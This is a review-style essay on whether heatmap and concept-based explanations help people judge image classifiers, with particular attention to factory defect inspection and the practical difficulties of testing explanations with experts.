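In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments with users, focusing on heatmaps. Heatmaps improved performance in some experiments, but often had no effect or harmed it. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference. The task mattered more, and Müller distinguishes two kinds of task.

In an image-focused task, people use a classifier to help them decide what an image shows, as inspectors and radiologists do. In an AI-focused task, people try to understand the classifier itself, for example by predicting its output or detecting a bias. This is closer to what a developer or an auditor does.

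Explanations helped less often in image-focused tasks than in AI-focused ones. In image-focused tasks, they usually helped only when the classifier was right, but an inspector needs help catching wrong labels. In AI-focused tasks, they usually helped only when the classifier was wrong. The review set no minimum standard for the quality of the experiments, so some of these patterns may rest on weak studies. The patterns fit the results for the radiologists but not those for the Siemens workers.

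*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* shows how much heatmaps can help with an AI-focused task, in this case learning to predict a classifier's output. One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three short training sessions, participants who trained without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs correctly, while those who trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84%. In a second task, with leaves from two families that people can't tell apart by shape, accuracy was 79% without heatmaps and 86% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

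The third task used a classifier that often confused two kinds of fox. People who had trained without heatmaps predicted 59% of its outputs, and none of the six heatmap methods led to a significant improvement. The researchers attribute this to a known limitation of heatmaps, which show where the important features are but not what they are. A heatmap can reveal that a classifier uses the snow, but not which property of a fox's ear it uses. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when they highlighted more similar-looking regions for the two labels. For the same reason, a heatmap can show a developer that a classifier uses the lot number, but it can't show an inspector why the classifier called a joint cracked rather than merely dull.

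In the same experiment, deletion scores didn't predict how useful a heatmap method was, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Agreement with people's annotations isn't a good predictor either. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much heatmaps overlapped with boxes around the objects, and compared this with how well people judged the labels. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday objects. All the correlations for dog breeds and for extremal perturbation were between −0.12 and 0.07. To find out whether heatmaps help its inspectors, a factory has to let them use heatmaps and count their mistakes.

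### Which kind of expertise helps

The results for everyday objects and dog breeds suggest that people need to be able to recognise the labelled categories to benefit from an explanation. Nearly everyone can recognise a teapot, so they can tell when the label "teapot" is wrong. Someone who can't tell two breeds of mountain dog apart gains little from a heatmap that marks the dog's body.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 experts, who were researchers in machine learning and computer vision rather than specialists in the subject of the images. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, and the six who saw similar training images judged 76.7% correctly. Lay people scored 72.6% and 76.1% with the same aids. The expert groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that knowing how heatmaps work makes people better at using them to find mistakes.

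The radiologists didn't catch more wrong predictions with heatmaps, even though they had the expertise to tell whether a marked region was a good reason for the label. Lay people, who lack such expertise, benefited almost as much from the circuit-board heatmaps as factory workers did. Müller found only limited evidence on how users' expertise affects the results.

Whether users can verify the prediction may better explain the differences. Müller cites a 2023 review by Fok and Weld, who suggested that explanations help only to the extent that they help users do this. The Siemens heatmap led to a spot that anyone could compare with a faultless board. The chocolate highlight made verification easy when it was in the right place, but discouraged people from looking elsewhere when it wasn't. On an X-ray or a photograph of an unfamiliar dog, the heatmap narrowed down where to look but didn't make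 the label easier to confirm.

People's trust in the classifier matters too. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points over predictions alone. The participants had also seen systematically biased explanations, which Senoner and colleagues think may have reduced their trust and so made the explanations less helpful. A factory may face the same problem if its inspectors see several misleading heatmaps in their first week.

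### Written explanations

People can value explanations that don't improve their decisions. In a study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, participants believed most of the wrong predictions they saw. The researchers also asked them how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

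Adding text to a heatmap could make it easier to understand, or just more persuasive. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write plain-language descriptions of seven visual explanations, including a heatmap of a circuit board from the Siemens study. They then showed 128 people the visual explanations with and without the text.

On a five-point scale, the text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Rated understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. However, Truss and colleagues didn't test whether participants had understood the explanation correctly, or whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. If the text increases trust in right and wrong predictions equally, it could lead inspectors to miss more of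 the classifier's mistakes.

The text may also have increased trust for reasons unrelated to the image. The researchers told the language model to present the heatmap as an aid to human decisions and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board therefore included the claim that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That claim could make readers trust the prediction more even if they ignored the heatmap. A fair test would leave out such claims and include boards that the classifier had labelled wrongly.

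### Explanations made of parts

Another approach is to build a classifier whose explanations are faithful by design. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) does this with a vision transformer. An ordinary transformer mixes information between patches, so evidence credited to a bird's wing may come from the head. Their classifier processes the parts separately and then in pairs. The label's score is the exact sum of the contributions from parts and pairs.

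To test how faithful these explanations were, they removed parts of the image and compared the effect on the score with each part's contribution according to the explanation. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for six competing classifiers that explain labels through image regions.

A pilot study with 33 people showed a much smaller advantage. Participants saw explanations for four possible bird species and had to pick the correct one, or predict which one the classifier had chosen:

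| Explanation | Correct species | Classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|
| separate parts and pairs | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT (example patches) | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer (discovered parts) | 25.3% | 33.3% |

Participants scored highest with the new explanations in both tasks, but Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method. If that is the number, the lead over Grad-CAM was three answers in identifying the species and 13 in predicting the classifier's choice. One would expect a more faithful explanation to help more with prediction, since it describes the classifier and not the bird. The study had no group without explanations, and the participants weren't selected for their knowledge of birds.

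Tomczyk and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Studies with domain experts are rarer still. The two experiments by Senoner and colleagues include only ten images in total that the program got wrong. Testing whether explanations help experts catch wrong labels would require many more mistakes of different kinds, including some where the heatmap marks a convincing but irrelevant spot.

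## What makes these tests hard in industry?

A factory that wants its inspectors to test explanations faces problems that researchers using public photographs of dogs and birds rarely have. Its images are confidential, few people can judge them, and its classifier may make only a few mistakes a month. A case from metal casting shows why such a test can be worthwhile and why outsiders can rarely check the result.

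### Secret images

In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on photographs from a real inspection project by the German company Deevio. The photographs showed 139 sound castings and 141 defective ones, most of which had pinholes (small pores in the metal). The classifier labelled every test image correctly.

To find out what the model had learned, they used their own automatic concept-finding method, SPACE. It cuts the photographs into squares, keeps the 10% that Grad-CAM rates as most important, and fills a whole image with copies of each square. It then groups squares that produce similar activations and uses TCAV to measure how consistently each group raises the score for "defective". An older method, ACE, instead enlarges small pieces to the size of the whole image, so a pinhole can look like a large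 hole.

ACE and SPACE explained the same classifier differently. ACE found no concept specific to pinholes and wrongly suggested that the classifier relied only on a yellow line along an edge of the part. With SPACE, pinholes were one of the two most important concepts, but the yellow line and some letters on the back of the part also mattered.

A domain expert explained why. The defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different identifying letters. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the mould, just as the circuit-board classifier might learn the lot number. The expert's knowledge of how the parts were made helped more here than skill at spotting pinholes.

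Posada-Moreno and colleagues left out the pictures of the letters, the most interesting evidence, to protect confidentiality. The casting photographs aren't public either. The company could have strengthened the finding by casting sound parts in both moulds and checking whether the classifier labelled them differently.

A company can bring in a few outside raters under confidentiality agreements, but other teams still can't repeat the study. Without showing any products, the company can publish the exact questions, the number of images for each label, and every rater's verdict on every numbered image, including the verdicts on control heatmaps. Other researchers could then recalculate the agreement and use the same procedure on their own images, but they couldn't tell whether the inspectors had marked the right places. The same inspectors could also judge a batch of public images, which the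 company could publish in full. If outside raters were much stricter than the inspectors on that batch, readers would know to be careful with the verdicts on the confidential images.

### A detector that returns only boxes

A factory that buys its detector may get only boxes, labels and scores, which rules out most concept methods. For example, *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) measures how sensitive a box is to a concept by passing gradients back through the network from the output for that box's label. If the detector missed an object, the method searches the raw boxes, including the weak ones the detector would later discard, for those that best match the object's position. Without the raw boxes, a factory can't tell whether its detector almost reported a missed crack or had no box there at all.

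Access can be a problem even with an open model. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues tested LIME, RISE and D-RISE on YOLOv8, a detector whose internal numbers are public. The usual software for running it returns only the most likely label for each box, although D-RISE needs the probabilities of all labels. They didn't want to modify the detector, so they dropped the label from D-RISE's comparison between the target box t and each new box j:

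s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × Oⱼ

This weighting ignores changes in the label. Suppose that hiding part of a solder joint changes the label from "crack" to "scratch", with a score of 0.8 and a box that has an IoU of 0.9 with the original. The mask still gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The heatmap can then explain why there is a box but not why its label is "crack". The software returns each box's label, so a simple improvement would be to count only boxes that keep the original one.

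The deletion test that Andres and colleagues define, D-Deletion, includes this check. After each round of removing pixels, it looks for boxes that have the target's label and overlap with the target by more than a set minimum, and records the highest score among them. If there is no such box, it records zero. As in other deletion tests, a lower area under the curve is better. (Florez-Zela's pedestrian study used a version that multiplies the score by the IoU.)

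The position of the box matters when an image contains several identical objects. One of their two data sets consists of seven photographs of a robot's work area, where the robot assembles battery kits. These were the results for the individual batteries:

| Method | Hottest pixel in the right box | Ordinary deletion score | D-Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32% | 0.755 | 0.281 |
| RISE | 1% | 0.766 | 0.436 |
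| D-RISE | 100% | 0.621 | 0.031 |

An ordinary deletion test makes D-RISE look poor because the detector still finds other batteries after the program removes the one being explained. D-Deletion shows that the detection of that battery disappears almost immediately. LIME and RISE did badly because they make one heatmap for all the batteries together.

The other data set has 96 photographs of a person working next to a robot arm. Each shows at most one gripper, so the two tests should nearly agree, but D-RISE scored 0.278 for the gripper on the ordinary test and 0.006 on D-Deletion. Removing pixels may have moved the box too far from the original or caused the detector to report a gripper somewhere else, so a very low D-Deletion score doesn't necessarily mean that the detector no longer finds any gripper.

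No expert rated these heatmaps, and the only references were boxes around the objects. The study is still useful to a factory with a closed detector, because it shows that a reduced form of D-RISE works without the label probabilities. Andres and colleagues also mention BODEM, a method for systems that return only the positions of objects.

These methods get less information if the vendor's system hides weak detections. With a cut-off at 0.5, a crack disappears from the output whether a mask lowers its score to 0.45 or to 0.05. The factory can best deal with this before the purchase, by asking for raw boxes and all label probabilities in the contract. If the vendor refuses, an auditor could still run tests on the vendor's premises, or the factory could photograph real boards before and after a repair.

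### Too few people who know the product

Even the experiment at a Siemens factory had only 56 workers. A smaller company may have two or three people who can judge a particular defect, and they also have other work to do.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, most of them data scientists, at 20 companies about how they try to understand their models. The paper uses the term "model breakers" for people, including domain experts, who check a model against their knowledge of the subject. These experts help choose test cases where the right output is clear and recognise correlations that make no sense in practice. This work takes many meetings, and a doctor who builds hospital models described giving feedback about every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again".

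The explanation methods didn't make these conversations much easier. Many interviewees had tried LIME or SHAP but were generally uneasy about them. One got very different results from LIME depending on the random seed. Others found it hard to know what their colleagues outside data science didn't know. Only one of the 22 interviewees worked in manufacturing, and Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and referrals, so the interviews don't represent factories in general.

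Close cooperation with developers can also bias an expert's judgement. An expert who has advised them for months knows what they hope the network has learned, and may be too generous with an explanation that seems to confirm it. If a factory has three experts, it could let two of them help with development and keep the third for the test. But with only one independent verdict, it can't measure how well independent experts agree.

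Experts may not agree with each other. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), five domain experts rated 27 written explanations from a language model that recommends maintenance for industrial equipment. The kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28, largely because one expert's ratings differed from the rest. For some types of equipment, the experts disagreed about how detailed an explanation should be. Those explanations were text, but inspectors could easily disagree in the same way about whether a heatmap should mark a crack or the whole joint. Discussing a few practice examples beforehand would help to settle that.

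Non-experts can do some of the work. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025), two specialists from the New York Canal Corporation and eight other people judged regions that a model had marked as damaged, along with the model's reasons. The eight had read an official inspection report first. The specialists were better at rejecting false alarms, and the paper suggests that non-experts could review the regions first to reduce the specialists' workload. In a test of explanations, non-experts might reject a mark whose meaning only a specialist would recognise, so the specialists should also see a random sample of what the others rejected.

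### Inspectors at an electronics company

The largest industrial project on the subject is EXPLAIN, which ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. According to ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, it covered eight use cases and took four prototypes to a technology readiness level of at least 6, which usually means a demonstration in a realistic environment. In the project's guidebook for companies, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, most of the cases use sensor readings, for example from power plants and paper mills, and one uses images.

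Prodrive and Marantz Electronics (MEK), both in the Netherlands, worked on circuit board inspection. The developers went through three rounds of designs. The dashboard showed a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most beside a picture of a component that met the requirements. Users found this reference picture very helpful, which fits the results at Siemens, where workers had a similar picture.

Users also suggested that an unclear or incorrect explanation could be a sign that the model had misread the image, and that such images should be added to the training set. But more training won't help if the heatmap method is at fault. The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and its explanations separately, but warns that operators often don't distinguish between them, which makes it hard to get them to judge the explanation alone.

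The guidebook reports users' comments on the circuit-board dashboard but no scores, so the case is evidence of what inspectors want but not of whether they can tell a true explanation from a false one. Prodrive now uses a visual inspection tool internally that lets non-experts set up automatic inspections. A company with such a tool could add a proper test with little extra work, for example by mixing some boards with known wrong labels and some control heatmaps into the normal workload and counting how many of each the inspectors accept. It would have to recheck those boards before shipping them.

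### Labels that nobody can see in the image

Some labels rely on information that the photograph may not show. *Semiconductor Defect Pattern Classification by Self-Proliferation-and-Attention Neural Network* (2022) describes wafer defects partly by their chemistry. A "Flask" defect contains aluminium and oxygen and mainly comes from an ageing part in the machine that deposits thin layers on the wafer, so engineers can use the label to identify which part to replace. A picture may show the particle's shape, but not necessarily what it is made of.

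A label can also come from a later test. *Defect Detection on Semiconductor Wafers by Distribution Analysis* (2021) presents a method for predicting early in production which chips will be defective. It uses measurements, but a factory could also train an image classifier using the results of an electrical test at the end of the line as labels. An inspector might then see nothing wrong in the region a heatmap marks, even though the network has detected a real sign of a defect there.

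Inspectors can't always see why a board failed, which limits the score that even a perfect heatmap method can get. Suppose 100 boards fail the electrical test and an inspector can see the cause on only 60 of them. If the inspector rejects every heatmap for the other 40, the acceptance rate can't exceed 60%. Inspectors should first look at each board without a heatmap and say whether they can see a reason for the label. The study can then report results for the two groups separately. For boards without a visible reason, engineers could check the heatmap by cutting open the joint it marks, or by replacing the marked component and repeating the electrical test.

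Other labels depend on a company's own rules. According to the EXPLAIN Project, inspectors of finished electronics also consider each customer's requirements, so the same scratch might be acceptable for one customer but not another. Outside raters would need these rules in writing. The inspectors wanted to know which criterion a board had failed, which a heatmap doesn't show.

Labels can also be wrong. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, trained a classifier to sort pictures of carbon-fibre fabric into "fold", "gap" and "normal", and then searched it for concepts. The concept for gaps also appeared in some images labelled "normal", which did contain gaps of various sizes. The labels may have been mistakes, or the gaps may have been too small to count.

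Using explanations to choose which labels an expert checks is sensible, but it can bias a later test. If the expert corrects only labels that conflict with an explanation, the corrections will mostly make the explanation look better. The expert also needs to check a random sample of the remaining labels.

### Defects without outlines

Factories often record that a part is defective but not where, so there is nothing to compare a heatmap with. Researchers usually look at a few examples instead. Elion, Tabti and Budynek did this at the French company FieldBox.ai in *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*. They trained the convolutional network VGG16 and a small vision transformer on two public data sets, one of 7,348 photographs of castings and the other of 1,800 photographs of steel strip with six kinds of surface defect.

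They made heatmaps with two methods for each network and compared them by eye. They recommended Grad-CAM over occlusion for the convolutional network, partly because its heatmaps were tighter and partly because it was faster (89 milliseconds per casting versus 160). For the transformer, they preferred layer-wise relevance propagation to Attention Rollout, because rollout can't explain a particular label. The heatmaps also suggested why some labels were wrong. In one case, unusual lighting seemed to have made a sound casting look defective.

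A tight heatmap can still be wrong, and no inspectors took part in the study. Elion and colleagues present the work as preliminary and propose scoring heatmaps against outlined defects in future.

A factory can run these tests without outlining every defect. One click in the middle of each defect could be enough for a rough hit rate, if the factory counts any hit within a set distance of the click. For the overlap scores, inspectors could outline a random sample of perhaps 100 defects. If two inspectors outline the same sample, the agreement between them also gives the factory a ceiling for those scores.

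Another option is to plant defects in known places. A technician could photograph an undamaged board, crack one joint, and photograph the board again from the same position. A program could then find the changed pixels without an inspector's help. The pair would also test faithfulness, as photographs taken before and after a repair do.

A planted defect, such as a deliberately cracked joint, may look different from one caused by months of heating and cooling. If technicians handle only the training boards labelled "defective", the network may learn to recognise fingerprints or tool marks instead of the damage. They should therefore handle some sound boards in the same way without damaging them.

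Researchers can make whole data sets like this and publish them, since the images show no secret product. For the carbon-fibre study, Posada-Moreno and colleagues pressed 25 stacks of fabric onto a form whose curves and edges tend to cause defects, and photographed the results. For the same paper, they also took 1,800 photographs of glass-fibre fabric in six classes, including punctures, broken threads and three kinds of stitching.

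An expert compared the five most important concepts in the glass-fibre classifier with the cues he used in his inspections, and all five matched. This is one of the few cases where an industrial expert judged concepts from a network, but it is weak evidence because he was the only judge, he had no control concepts to reject, and the paper gives no score. Both fabric data sets are public, so another team could repeat the comparison with several textile inspectors.

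### Few defects and even fewer mistakes

Modern classifiers can learn from very few examples of defects. Huang, Sieg and colleagues (2025), in *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, classified 11 types of defect on wafers from IBM's plant in Albany. They reached over 90% accuracy with fewer than 15 images per type.

Fifteen images are far too few to evaluate an explanation method. If an inspector accepts the heatmaps for 12 of 15 defects, the acceptance rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. The tests by Andres and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their set of photographs of a person and a robot included only 18 test images. On this set, the D-Deletion scores for D-RISE with four sizes of the same detector were 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.23, in an order unrelated to size. With so few images, it is hard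 to tell whether such differences are meaningful.

Missed defects are even rarer than defects. Suppose one board in 100 is defective and the classifier finds 95% of the defects. It then misses five in every 10,000 boards, so a test with 100 missed defects would need 200,000 boards. Somebody would also have to find the misses, since the classifier has labelled these boards "sound". Many would be found only in a later test of the board or when a customer complains.

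The factory can save every defective board over several years, or plant defects where it has too few real ones. It can also show inspectors a higher share of defects than normal. In the Siemens experiment, 14% of the images showed a defective board. The results then have to be reweighted before they apply to a normal day's production, and inspectors may search less carefully when almost every board is fine.

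### New products and new versions

A product may change before the factory has collected enough images of it. *Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) uses microscope images of three product technologies from the chip maker Infineon, one with a plain background, one with horizontal lines, and one with squares of different sizes. The paper treats them as separate domains because a classifier that works on one may fail on another. Explanations need separate tests for the same reason. A heatmap method that finds scratches on the plain background may highlight the printed lines on the next product.

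The model also changes. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said that problems with understanding a model arise after deployment, when the data no longer look like the training data or a new version replaces the old one. Some of them compare versions on the same data, so that any difference must come from the model.

A factory could do the same with explanations by keeping a fixed set of images with its inspectors' outlines and rerunning the overlap scores, deletion tests and planted-defect tests after every update. The inspectors would have no extra work until there was a new product, when they would need to draw a few dozen new outlines. Concept names can be checked in a similar way. In their fabric study, Posada-Moreno and colleagues propose testing whether the network still detects the original visual cues in other materials, such as basalt or flax. If the "gap" concept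 no longer responds to gaps in a new fabric, the name is no longer reliable, even if the classifier still performs well.

### What public images can replace

Public data sets solve several of these problems. Anyone can show the outlined defects in MVTec AD to outside raters. For example, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) collected 582 responses from 32 online participants about images from MVTec AD and a similar collection, VisA. Participants said whether each prediction seemed correct and whether its explanation helped. They were not told whether the prediction was correct, but the server recorded it, so the study could identify explanations that made wrong predictions look convincing.

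But lay people can take part only because the defects are easy to see. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested SPACE on public images of cracked concrete and damaged metal nuts, they decided themselves which concepts were right, reasoning that experts and non-experts know almost the same things about such defects. That is probably true, so tests on these images can't show what expert judgement adds. The public datasets also don't provide access to anyone who knows which mould each part came from.

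Public images can also be too easy for the networks. On the steel images, both networks at FieldBox.ai got only one test image wrong, and it was the same image. On the castings, they made nine and three mistakes among 715 test images, for accuracies of 98.7% and 99.6%. These are too few mistakes to test whether explanations help inspectors catch wrong labels.

The WM-811K collection of wafer maps is a more specialised stand-in, but its images aren't photographs, so they have no glare, dirt or printed lot numbers to mislead a network. The pattern that defines the label is also visible, unlike the hidden cause of an electrical fault.

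Data sets such as WM-811K and MVTec AD are best for ruling out bad methods before an inspector spends time on them. Jia and colleagues base their audit procedure on these two. They first decide what the explanation is for, then test it against random heatmaps and with different ways of removing pixels. A method that passes still needs testing on the factory's own images.

Many industrial papers do not study whether explanations affect operators' trust. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, apply several heatmap methods to public images of castings and metal surfaces. They argue that explanations can support trust in such systems, but say that studying operators' trust is beyond the scope of their work.

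### The missing study

There seems to be no published study in which a company's experts judged the concepts assigned to subnetworks of its own object detector. Companies may have done this internally, but they have good reasons not to publish the results.

The Deevio case comes closest to such a test because it used a company's images and an expert's knowledge, and it exposed a real fault. But the network was a classifier, the concepts came from a single layer, and nobody scored the expert's judgements. The work on battery kits and robot arms used detectors, but it produced heatmaps without concept names or expert ratings.

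A company could avoid much of the secrecy by using a discontinued product. It would need to have trained the detector itself, so that engineers could examine the network and switch off the parts they had named. Retired inspectors might still remember the product, and could name its defects without having worked with the developers. The company could then publish the photographs, the network and every verdict, because competitors would learn little from a discontinued circuit board.
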